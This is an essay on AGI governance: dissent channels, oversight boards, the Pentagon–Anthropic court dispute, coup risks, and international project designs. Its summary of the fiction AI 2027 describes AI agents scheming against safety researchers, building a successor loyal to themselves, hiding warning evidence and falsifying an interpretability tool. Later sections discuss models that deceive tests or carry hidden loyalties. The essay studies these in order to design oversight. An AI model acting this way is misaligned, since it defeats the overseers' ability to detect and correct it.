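Some concerns would never set off a trigger. An engineer might believe that the tests were poor, or that managers were hiding a model's bad behaviour with quick fixes. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that obliges the project to settle the dispute, since many existing channels only make sure that leaders know about it. She bases it on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission process in which three people review the complaint, ideally technical experts from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AGI project, they might come from the audit team. The engineer could appeal against the decision, and could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case. Anonymity is important because some agencies have retaliated against dissenters despite rules forbidding it.

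Engineers on a classified project cannot lawfully take secret evidence to a newspaper, so they would need a protected official channel. Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, can receive whistleblowers' disclosures, examine records and demand information. The Defense Department must send Congress its inspector general's findings twice a year and publish them within 60 days, leaving out anything that could harm national security. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the AGI project, with technically qualified staff.

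The legal protection has gaps. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints says it is "untested" whether the law covers employees who use a dissent channel. A 2013 law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer who suspected that a model was deceiving its testers might be unable to prove that the danger was substantial or specific. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to cover dissent channels explicitly and to consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress would also have to decide which investigators and legislators could see the evidence, because otherwise an engineer might go to the right office and find that nobody there had the necessary clearance.

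### Rivals, verification and automated research

The geopolitics division would track other countries' progress and prepare for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese success in building AGI, the theft of model weights, and a coup from inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the teams building AGI because they could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify faster work. She suggests responding to a coup with an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but these might not help if the people with authority to order them were among the plotters.

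The verification project would develop ways to check that countries were obeying a treaty on AI. Inspectors can measure how far a nuclear plant has enriched its uranium, but an AI data centre has no physical traces that show whether its chips have done forbidden work. One solution is to build controls into the chips. This work is less sensitive than work on the models, so a national laboratory could do it outside the secret project and invite foreign scientists to help. In 1988, while their governments were still rivals, American and Soviet scientists worked together to test methods for monitoring nuclear explosions.

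Hastings-Woodhouse wants the plan for automated research to limit the authority of AI systems and list safety research for them to do. The plan would also set a firm limit on how much they could speed up the project, because if they made development 30 times faster, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

The fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) includes a committee that can stop an AI project but lacks most of these other features. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

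In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses an AI system, Agent-4, to do most of its research. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times. The White House then amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

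In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, while Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 works out which evidence would make the committee stop and prevents that evidence from appearing. In 2030, AI systems kill almost everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They question the copies separately, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. The president then merges the leading American companies' AGI projects, and the committee grows to include five to ten executives and five to ten officials, among them the president. Changes to the AI's written rules need the full committee's approval, and members can read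 one another's conversations with it.

These rules make it harder for one committee member to plot against the others, but they do little to protect people outside the committee. During the 2028 election, the committee decides how much help each candidate may get from superhuman AI. The committee includes the president and several allies but few supporters of the opposition. Enough members vote to treat the candidates roughly equally, but nothing outside the committee guarantees this. Humanity survives, with a very small group of people controlling the AI.

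The team that wrote the scenario describes it as a forecast and recommends neither ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down was the better choice, but they do not endorse the rest of the slowdown ending as a plan. They later called the extreme concentration of power in the committee undesirable. Team members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI takeover does not happen first.

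The 6–4 votes are a storytelling device and don't show how a real committee would vote, but they illustrate why the voting rule matters. If continuing had required a two-thirds majority, as it might under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, it would have needed seven of the ten votes, so Agent-4 would have lost in both endings. Its supporters could still have tried to persuade one more member, or claimed that the decision did not need a vote.

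The committee also differs from both the nuclear safety board and the proposed AGI board in other ways:

| | Nuclear safety board | Proposed AGI board | Fictional committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Statute | Statute | Amended contract |
| Members | Five civilian experts | Mainly civilian technical experts | Company leaders and officials |
| Power | Makes recommendations | Approves or refuses major steps | Manages the project |
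| Vote needed for a risky step | None | Supermajority | Simple majority |
| If it cannot meet | Work continues | Major steps have to wait | Not stated |

### Empty seats, late information and the pressure to continue

The DNFSB's recent history shows how a president can weaken a board without changing the law, by not filling its seats. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* reports that the board fell to two members in January 2025 and lost its quorum for the second time in two years. A law passed for the 2020 fiscal year had stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended. By October only Patricia Lee was left, and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) noted that Trump had nominated nobody since returning to office.

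The DNFSB nevertheless kept working, at what *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) calls limited capacity. An April 2026 letter signed by Lee (DNFSB, 2026) describes a government funding lapse during which the Energy Department sent home most of its nuclear security agency's federal staff. Contractors continued their nuclear work, and the board continued to oversee them. Even a badly weakened board was useful because it did not depend on the agency it oversaw.

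The Energy Department can carry on without a functioning DNFSB because it does not need the board's approval. The AGI project would need its board's approval for each major step, so a president who wanted it to advance would have to fill any empty seats. That president might choose compliant members, or ask Congress for a waiver on the grounds that an empty board was holding up national defence. Congress could make this harder by letting members stay until their successors arrived and by stating that a step is not approved if the board lacks a quorum.

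Members would also need protection from dismissal. Congress could allow the president to remove them only for misconduct, but the Trump administration has argued in court that such limits are unconstitutional for officials who exercise executive power. This argument would apply more strongly to a board that can veto a government project than to one that only gives advice, so the veto in Hastings-Woodhouse's design could make members easier to remove.

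Board members could keep their jobs and still know too little, because most of their information would come from the project. The DNFSB has a legal right of access to nuclear facilities, but it told Congress in January that it was concerned about delays in receiving reports and requested access (DNFSB, 2026). The energy secretary had not formally refused any request for information. An AGI project could also delay its board without breaking a rule, and in a field that changes quickly, a late answer may be nearly as bad as none.

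Hastings-Woodhouse's design lets the board draw on audit reports, risk estimates and dissenting engineers, each of which could reveal something that managers had left out. The design also requires a safety case, so the project cannot win approval by saying nothing. But all these sources might rely on the same tests, and a model that could deceive the tests could mislead everyone at once. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds a tool for reading AI systems' thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every trial, then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The slowdown ending suggests a better defence, in which outsiders are brought in to question separate copies of the model and compare the answers.

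Speed would make the problem worse. At one point in the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. If the board received only quarterly reports, each would cover about 13 years of progress. The triggers for computing power and new capabilities would prompt some reports sooner, but people would still need time to understand them. The rest of the design may therefore not work without the limit on automated research.

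Even well-informed board members would feel pressure to continue if a rival was close behind. With a single project, the board would not have to worry about less cautious American competitors, but it would have no authority over China. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that the United States tell China about a serious pause, ideally show it verifiable evidence of the danger, and begin talks on a treaty. The separate geopolitics division should also give the board a less biased estimate of the American lead.

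The *AI 2027* team has since put more weight on an agreement between countries than on a better committee. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one. Under the plan, several companies in several countries would advance slowly, so it does not depend on a single national project.

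Without such an agreement, a board could still pause the work within whatever lead the United States had. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead while it builds a safer model, and recovers only because it has taken over its American competitors' computing power. A real project that had already merged those companies would have no such computing power left to add. If its lead was two months, each week of a pause would use up more than a tenth of it.

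## Legal limits on the government and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would decide whether a model is safe to train, and the government would then decide how to use it. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over how the government could use Anthropic's models. In the resulting cases, two federal courts ruled on whether the government may punish a supplier for insisting on limits that no law imposes, and they reached opposite results.

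### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes the terms. National security customers had a looser usage policy than the public, which let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses a target and launches a strike by itself. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

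The terms caused no recorded trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

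Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Because the Pentagon said it did not want either of the forbidden uses, the dispute was mainly about who would decide which uses were allowed.

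On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions or designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Lin observed that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as essential and the other as a danger to national security.

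Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The next day Michael emailed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to say they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

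The government's later measures were also inconsistent. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws. In June, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), the government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable, a constrained version of Mythos, three days after its release. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. If this commentator's account is right, the executive branch can take a model off the market in days without owning the company or asking Congress.

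### Who should decide

The government's case begins with the fact that Anthropic's directors are unelected, whereas voters choose the president, and Congress makes the laws and funds the armed forces. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". If suppliers could set limits beyond those in the law, a company could withhold its software from a war it opposed, and voters could do nothing about it.

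The Pentagon also argued, on practical grounds, that a commander who relies on a tool has to know beforehand that it will work. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

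In response, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and did not second-guess military expertise. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also stated publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation.

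The company also argued that the law is out of date, telling the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance of Americans possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies need a warrant to demand location records from a telephone company, but they can buy such records from data brokers. When the law developed, somebody had to read these records, which limited how many people an agency could follow. A model could combine millions of purchased records into profiles of individuals, and each purchase might be legal. A promise to act lawfully gives little protection in such a case, especially since the executive branch's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and secret programmes may never reach a court.

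The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve each operation, and weaker against fixed terms that both sides accepted in advance. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, though the December conversation explains why the Pentagon feared it. In November 2026 Michael described the restrictions much more broadly than the two prohibitions in the court record. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and weapons development.

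A supplier's refusal is also a poor substitute for legislation. It covers only that company's product, the company can abandon it when money is short, and the Pentagon had other vendors. Congress could settle the matter by prohibiting or permitting the two uses by law.

### Two rulings on the same events

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

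| | California ruling | Washington ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Missing procedural steps | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
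| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon supply chain lawful |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the difference between "adversary" and "any person", which is why only one of the two designations could survive even though both rested on the same facts. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but in its view the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under the 2018 Act as well, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

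The judges also read the same evidence differently. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court counted this as support for the fear that Claude might fail the military. Lin pointed out that the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that by then the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military model after delivery. The remaining worry was that Anthropic, which trains the model, could supply an altered version later. Any developer could in theory do this, and Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

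Lin's ruling still prevents the government from enforcing the wider ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department had retreated from Hegseth's announcement, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' Pentagon work, but other agencies may continue to use Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government might now use the 2018 Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans.

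On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

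The request was still undecided in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to accept it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. At the start of December 2026, the government had lost under one statute and won under the other, and the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain.

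### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to comply. The question matters beyond this dispute because the Act is the most obvious way for a president to start a national AI project without new legislation.

The government clearly has the power to give defence orders priority and to allocate materials and services. A company that can fill a priority order must accept it, and the president can also offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production. Officials can demand information about an industry, and President Biden used this power in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. Refusing a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. For a very large company, the threat of prison for its executives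 would matter more than the fine.

The president's power to dictate what the product must be is much less clear. An order for Claude as Anthropic already sold it would be an ordinary use of the Act. An order for Claude without the usage policy might be an order for the same product on different terms, or for something Anthropic does not supply. Under the regulations, a company may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could answer that the regulation refers to price and payment, and that a company can't escape the Act by writing its objections into its terms. The executive branch also wrote the regulation and could change it.

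An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, since the company would have to make something new and perhaps design it against its own judgement. Claiming most of the country's AI computing capacity, the step Hastings-Woodhouse described, would also be difficult because the Act restricts the president's power to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without significantly disrupting that market. Courts would probably defer to such findings, but they have never considered a claim on this scale.

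The Act does not let the president take ownership of a company. The original 1950 law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies under the Act would therefore need a new law.

### Seizure without Congress, and its price

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that the power to command the armed forces did not include taking private property to keep production going. The Defense Production Act still contained a requisition power at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met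 the conditions for using it.

Courts now rely mostly on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. He thought the president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. In 1947 Congress considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes but decided against it, so Truman's order fell into the weakest category.

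A president who sent officials to run an AI laboratory today would be in a position similar to Truman's when he seized the steel mills. Congress has given the president other powers over industry and let the power to requisition lapse. His lawyers could argue that AI is more urgent than steel was, or that Congress's silence does not forbid the takeover. But Truman lost in court even though he acted during a war that consumed steel.

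*Youngstown* restricts a president less when he uses government contracts to put pressure on a laboratory than when he tries to take it over. Anthropic relied on the case to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled for the company on free speech and fair procedure but rejected this argument, because Anthropic had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority.

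If Congress did authorize a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation". This normally means the property's market value when it is taken, measured by what the owner loses. It excludes any increase in value created by the government's own project. The protection covers trade secrets as well as buildings, so it could well apply to model weights. A temporary takeover can also require payment, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1951 in a case about a coal mine the government had seized during the Second World War.

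Anthropic's stock market listing in November gives an idea of what it would cost the government to take the company. Freedom Bunker quotes a valuation of almost $2 trillion and reports that the shares fell from a high of $115.10 to about $83.46 within a day. Because the price fell by more than a quarter, the hour chosen for the valuation could change the bill by hundreds of billions of dollars. Threats against a company can also lower its price before the government takes it, and a court would have to decide whether the owners should bear that loss.

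Priority orders would be much cheaper than a takeover. The government pays for what it orders, but may owe nothing to others who lose their supply. In 1918 it requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, and a customer lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed the customer nothing, because it had frustrated the contract without taking it. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose cloud provider had to give all its chips to a national project might go out of business without compensation.

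### Limits that outlast a president

A president can withdraw rules made by executive order as easily as abolish a board created the same way. Contract terms last only as long as both sides want the contract. Hegseth did not need a vote in Congress to demand that every supplier allow "any lawful use."

Both houses of Congress must agree to repeal a statute, and a judge can apply it against the people in charge. Anthropic won in California this way. Section 3252 required the secretary to consult the relevant officials, conclude in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees. Judge Lin could compare Hegseth's actions with these requirements, and found that he had considered no alternatives.

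The Washington ruling is a warning to anyone drafting such a law, because the 2018 Act contains similar duties and the appeals court still excused the missed steps and read "any person" to include a supplier with good motives. If the founders of a national project want to forbid domestic mass surveillance, they would do better to name and define it in the founding law than to require "responsible" use. The law would also have to state who can sue, because Anthropic could go to court only because it was a company that stood to lose contracts.

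Congress could also deny funding for the forbidden uses, so that officials who used a model for them would be spending public funds illegally. A president could still disobey these laws, but the officials whose help he needed would know they were breaking the law and might face prosecution under his successor.

### When AI does the work of officials and soldiers

Laws depend on people to carry them out. Lin's first order against the ban, in March, worked because staff at many agencies complied with it for five months. A general can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a tax official can refuse to audit the president's opponents. Even a ruler who controls the courts needs the cooperation of thousands of people like these.

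Aschenbrenner's safeguards depend on people whom a leader may not need once AI does their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger and describes three ways a small group could gain from it. The danger can come from heads of state, military officials or the heads of AI projects.

A government might buy AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, obeying whoever is at the top of the chain of command. This could leave nobody to refuse an illegal order, even though such obedience seems natural for an army. To prevent this, the government should decide before deployment that its systems serve the law and the institution rather than the institution's head, and should prevent any one official from changing the systems' instructions alone.

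Hidden loyalties are a different problem because the system appears to serve everyone. Davidson and Hadshar thought such loyalties would be easier to build into a single project's models. A model with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to any successors it helped to train. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend independent audits of models and of how developers trained them, and security inside the laboratory that stops a few insiders from secretly altering a model.

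The Pentagon had a similar fear that Anthropic would secretly build its own moral judgements into a model before delivery. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. But a government that takes this danger seriously in a supplier's model has reason to let outsiders check its own models for the same danger.

The last route is exclusive access. A few people could use systems far better than anyone else's to plan strategy, develop weapons or find weaknesses in computer networks, while courts, legislators and rival parties had nothing comparable. The paper proposes that several institutions share access to the strongest capabilities and that no one be allowed to use them in secret or alone.

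This argument is about future systems, and the evidence for it comes mostly from past coups and from what AI can already do in research and computer security. Armies and ministries still need many people, and those people remain a check. Nobody knows how much of their work AI would have to take over before a president could manage without them. Governments may pass that point gradually, through many separate purchases that each look like an ordinary saving on staff.

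### AI agents that obey the law

If human refusal is disappearing as a check, designers could try to build refusal into AI systems. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and others, proposes designing AI agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, even when the user orders otherwise. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and will break the law when doing so is likely to benefit the user. The law could impose duties directly on AI agents without granting them rights or treating them as persons.

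O'Keefe and his co-authors think it is especially important that AI agents follow the law in government, where they might have powers that now belong to police officers, prosecutors or soldiers. Congress could prohibit agencies from using agents in such roles unless developers had shown that the agents follow the law. An agent ordered to spy illegally on a judge would then decline, as a conscientious official would, but it would not need to investigate its superiors or act against them.

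The proposal is hard to apply when lawyers disagree, because the agent has to rely on someone's reading of the law. If it accepts the opinions of the president's lawyers, it will carry out any order they are willing to approve. If it waits for a court ruling, most orders will never get one. If it judges for itself, its developer gains great influence over the state by training the agent's legal judgement. Such a disagreement arose in Anthropic's two cases, where federal judges looked at the same events and differed over whether actions that the government's own lawyers had called lawful were lawful.

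A partial answer is to make refusal depend on how clear and serious the violation is. An agent could refuse to help cancel an election or fire on peaceful protesters, and refer ordinary disputes about procurement or privacy to a person with authority to decide. This would cover the most dangerous orders. It would do less to prevent harmful but arguably legal surveillance, one of Anthropic's two concerns, because an agent that obeys current law perfectly will also exploit its gaps.

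The other weak point is verification, because a model may behave lawfully in tests and differently in use, and someone who had given it a hidden loyalty would want it to pass. Inspectors would need access to the model's training and some assurance that the agency was running the version they had examined. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before the military uses it, but if a national project examined its own agents, the public would have to trust the organization whose conduct was in doubt.

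The Washington ruling adds a legal obstacle to requiring agents that refuse unlawful orders. The majority accepted that restrictions trained into Claude could count as a supply chain risk because they might prevent it from performing tasks that the Pentagon considers authorized and necessary. An agent designed to refuse unlawful orders might also refuse an order that the Pentagon considers lawful, and the department could cite the same reasoning to exclude the supplier. A law requiring such agents would have to bar the department from treating a refusal on specified legal grounds as a supply chain risk.

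### The same dispute inside a monopoly

Suppose that in 2025 the government had already merged the American AI laboratories into one national project, and that the staff who trained its model believed it was unfit for autonomous weapons. They could have written memos making the same arguments as Amodei's emails, and the secretary could have read them and ordered the work to continue. No usage policy would have prevented this, because the department would not have needed a contract to use its own model.

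The staff would have had weaker rights than the company. Lin's main ruling protected Anthropic as a private speaker criticizing the government. The government may restrict its employees' speech more than the public's, and in 2006 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect statements public employees make as part of their official duties. Those statements would usually include a memo about a model's faults. The engineers could have resigned, but with no other frontier developer in the country, they would have had to leave the field or move abroad, and their clearances might have prevented them from moving abroad.

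Anthropic could sue because the government had publicly named and punished it, but hardly anyone else could have. People who suspect that the government is watching them usually have to show that it probably is before they can sue, and in 2013 the Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who could not prove this about a secret programme. Anthropic's lawsuit made the emails, the four-page memorandum and the deadline public, so legislators could see them. A disagreement inside a classified project would probably have left no public record.

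However, Anthropic's refusal may have made the two uses more expensive and more public without making them impossible. The Pentagon could buy from other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Freedom Bunker cites CNBC reporting that the military also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

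The government's case for public control also depends on the number of suppliers. While the Pentagon has several vendors, it can do without any one of them, so a refusal does it little harm. If only one private company had a good enough model, its refusal would come close to the veto that Hegseth described, and the case for public control would be much stronger. A national project removes that veto, but it also removes the independence that allowed a supplier to object.

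The law that founds a national project would therefore have to give someone other than a supplier the power to object to how the government uses the models. Congress could prohibit particular uses, require the project to record what officials use its models for, and give an independent inspector access to those records and the right to ask a court to stop a forbidden use. It could also let lawyers with security clearances argue against the government in secret hearings, as they sometimes do in the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. The inspector would not have to satisfy investors or worry about losing a contract to a rival vendor, but would depend on Congress for a budget and, unless the law prevented it, on the president for the job.

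## Sharing control and profit with other countries in two proposals

Other governments could also have the power to object to what a national AI project does. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill proposes an international project in which the United States makes most decisions and eight partners can refuse some of them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development to companies and sell their shares around the world, so that foreigners own part of whatever the companies build. MacAskill and Bostrom both expect the host country to keep most of the power, but they try to give everyone else enough profit and influence to make racing, stealing or attacking less attractive.

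MacAskill says his note is work in progress, that he doesn't plan to continue this line of research, and that the details are almost certainly wrong. He made the plan concrete so that critics could find its faults, and so that a better-developed plan would exist if an unexpected event made governments want an international project quickly.

### The satellite precedent

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the network alone, because it had a long technical lead and COMSAT, the private company Congress created for the purpose in 1962, easily raised $200 million from investors. But President Kennedy's government wanted to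 win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a network on them would have defeated that purpose. The likely alternative was a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries.

In August 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The members invested capital and paid for the satellite links they used. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

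Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members, which required support from at least some Europeans. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

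Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The renegotiation promised in the interim agreements led to new terms, which from 1973 limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes. COMSAT gradually lost its role as manager.

Intelsat shows that a country with a commanding lead may accept limits on its control if it gets something in return, but it is weaker evidence that a country would do so with AGI. The armed forces could build separate classified satellites and leave Intelsat to carry civilian traffic, whereas one AI model may be useful for both commerce and war. The American negotiators also expected their lead to shrink, so they gave up later influence in return for control at the start. MacAskill and Hadshar recognize that a government expecting its lead in AI to grow might refuse this trade. Its partners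 should also worry about a growing lead, because MacAskill's draft treaty postpones the permanent terms until as late as five years after AGI, when the country with the most control over AGI might be in its strongest bargaining position.

America's allies would have more leverage in one respect than they did in 1964. The best AI chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, whereas the allies had no satellite technology that the United States needed then.

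### Members, outsiders and the limit on training

MacAskill's proposed project, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip industry depends on them. Companies, individuals and other countries could buy stakes later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. He does not propose China as a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse.

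The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because a long lead would let the developers stop at dangerous moments. He also thinks extra time will be worth more once AI systems can do much of the safety research. Cost is a serious obstacle, because on current trends, according to Forethought, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a run ten times that size would cost $10 trillion. MacAskill wants the project to start soon, before raising the money becomes politically impossible.

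Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. To get approval, a developer would have to let inspectors verify that it was not giving the model the ability to do a meaningful part of AI research. A company might therefore get permission to train a very large model for medicine or weather forecasting. The reasoning, given in a companion note in Forethought's series, is that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI research, and encourage helpful ones. The note says it is unclear whether developers can separate the two. A model that is good at medical research may also be good at AI research.

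Countries that stayed out of the project could still benefit from it if they were "in good standing". They would have to show that they had not tried to exceed the training limit without permission, and they must not have attacked member countries, including by hacking. In return they would receive:

- part of the profits;
- cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and the right to trade in AI products;
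- a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty;
- a fair share of any resources that AI made newly valuable.

A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Only members could buy the most advanced chips, which would also make it harder for outsiders to break the training limit.

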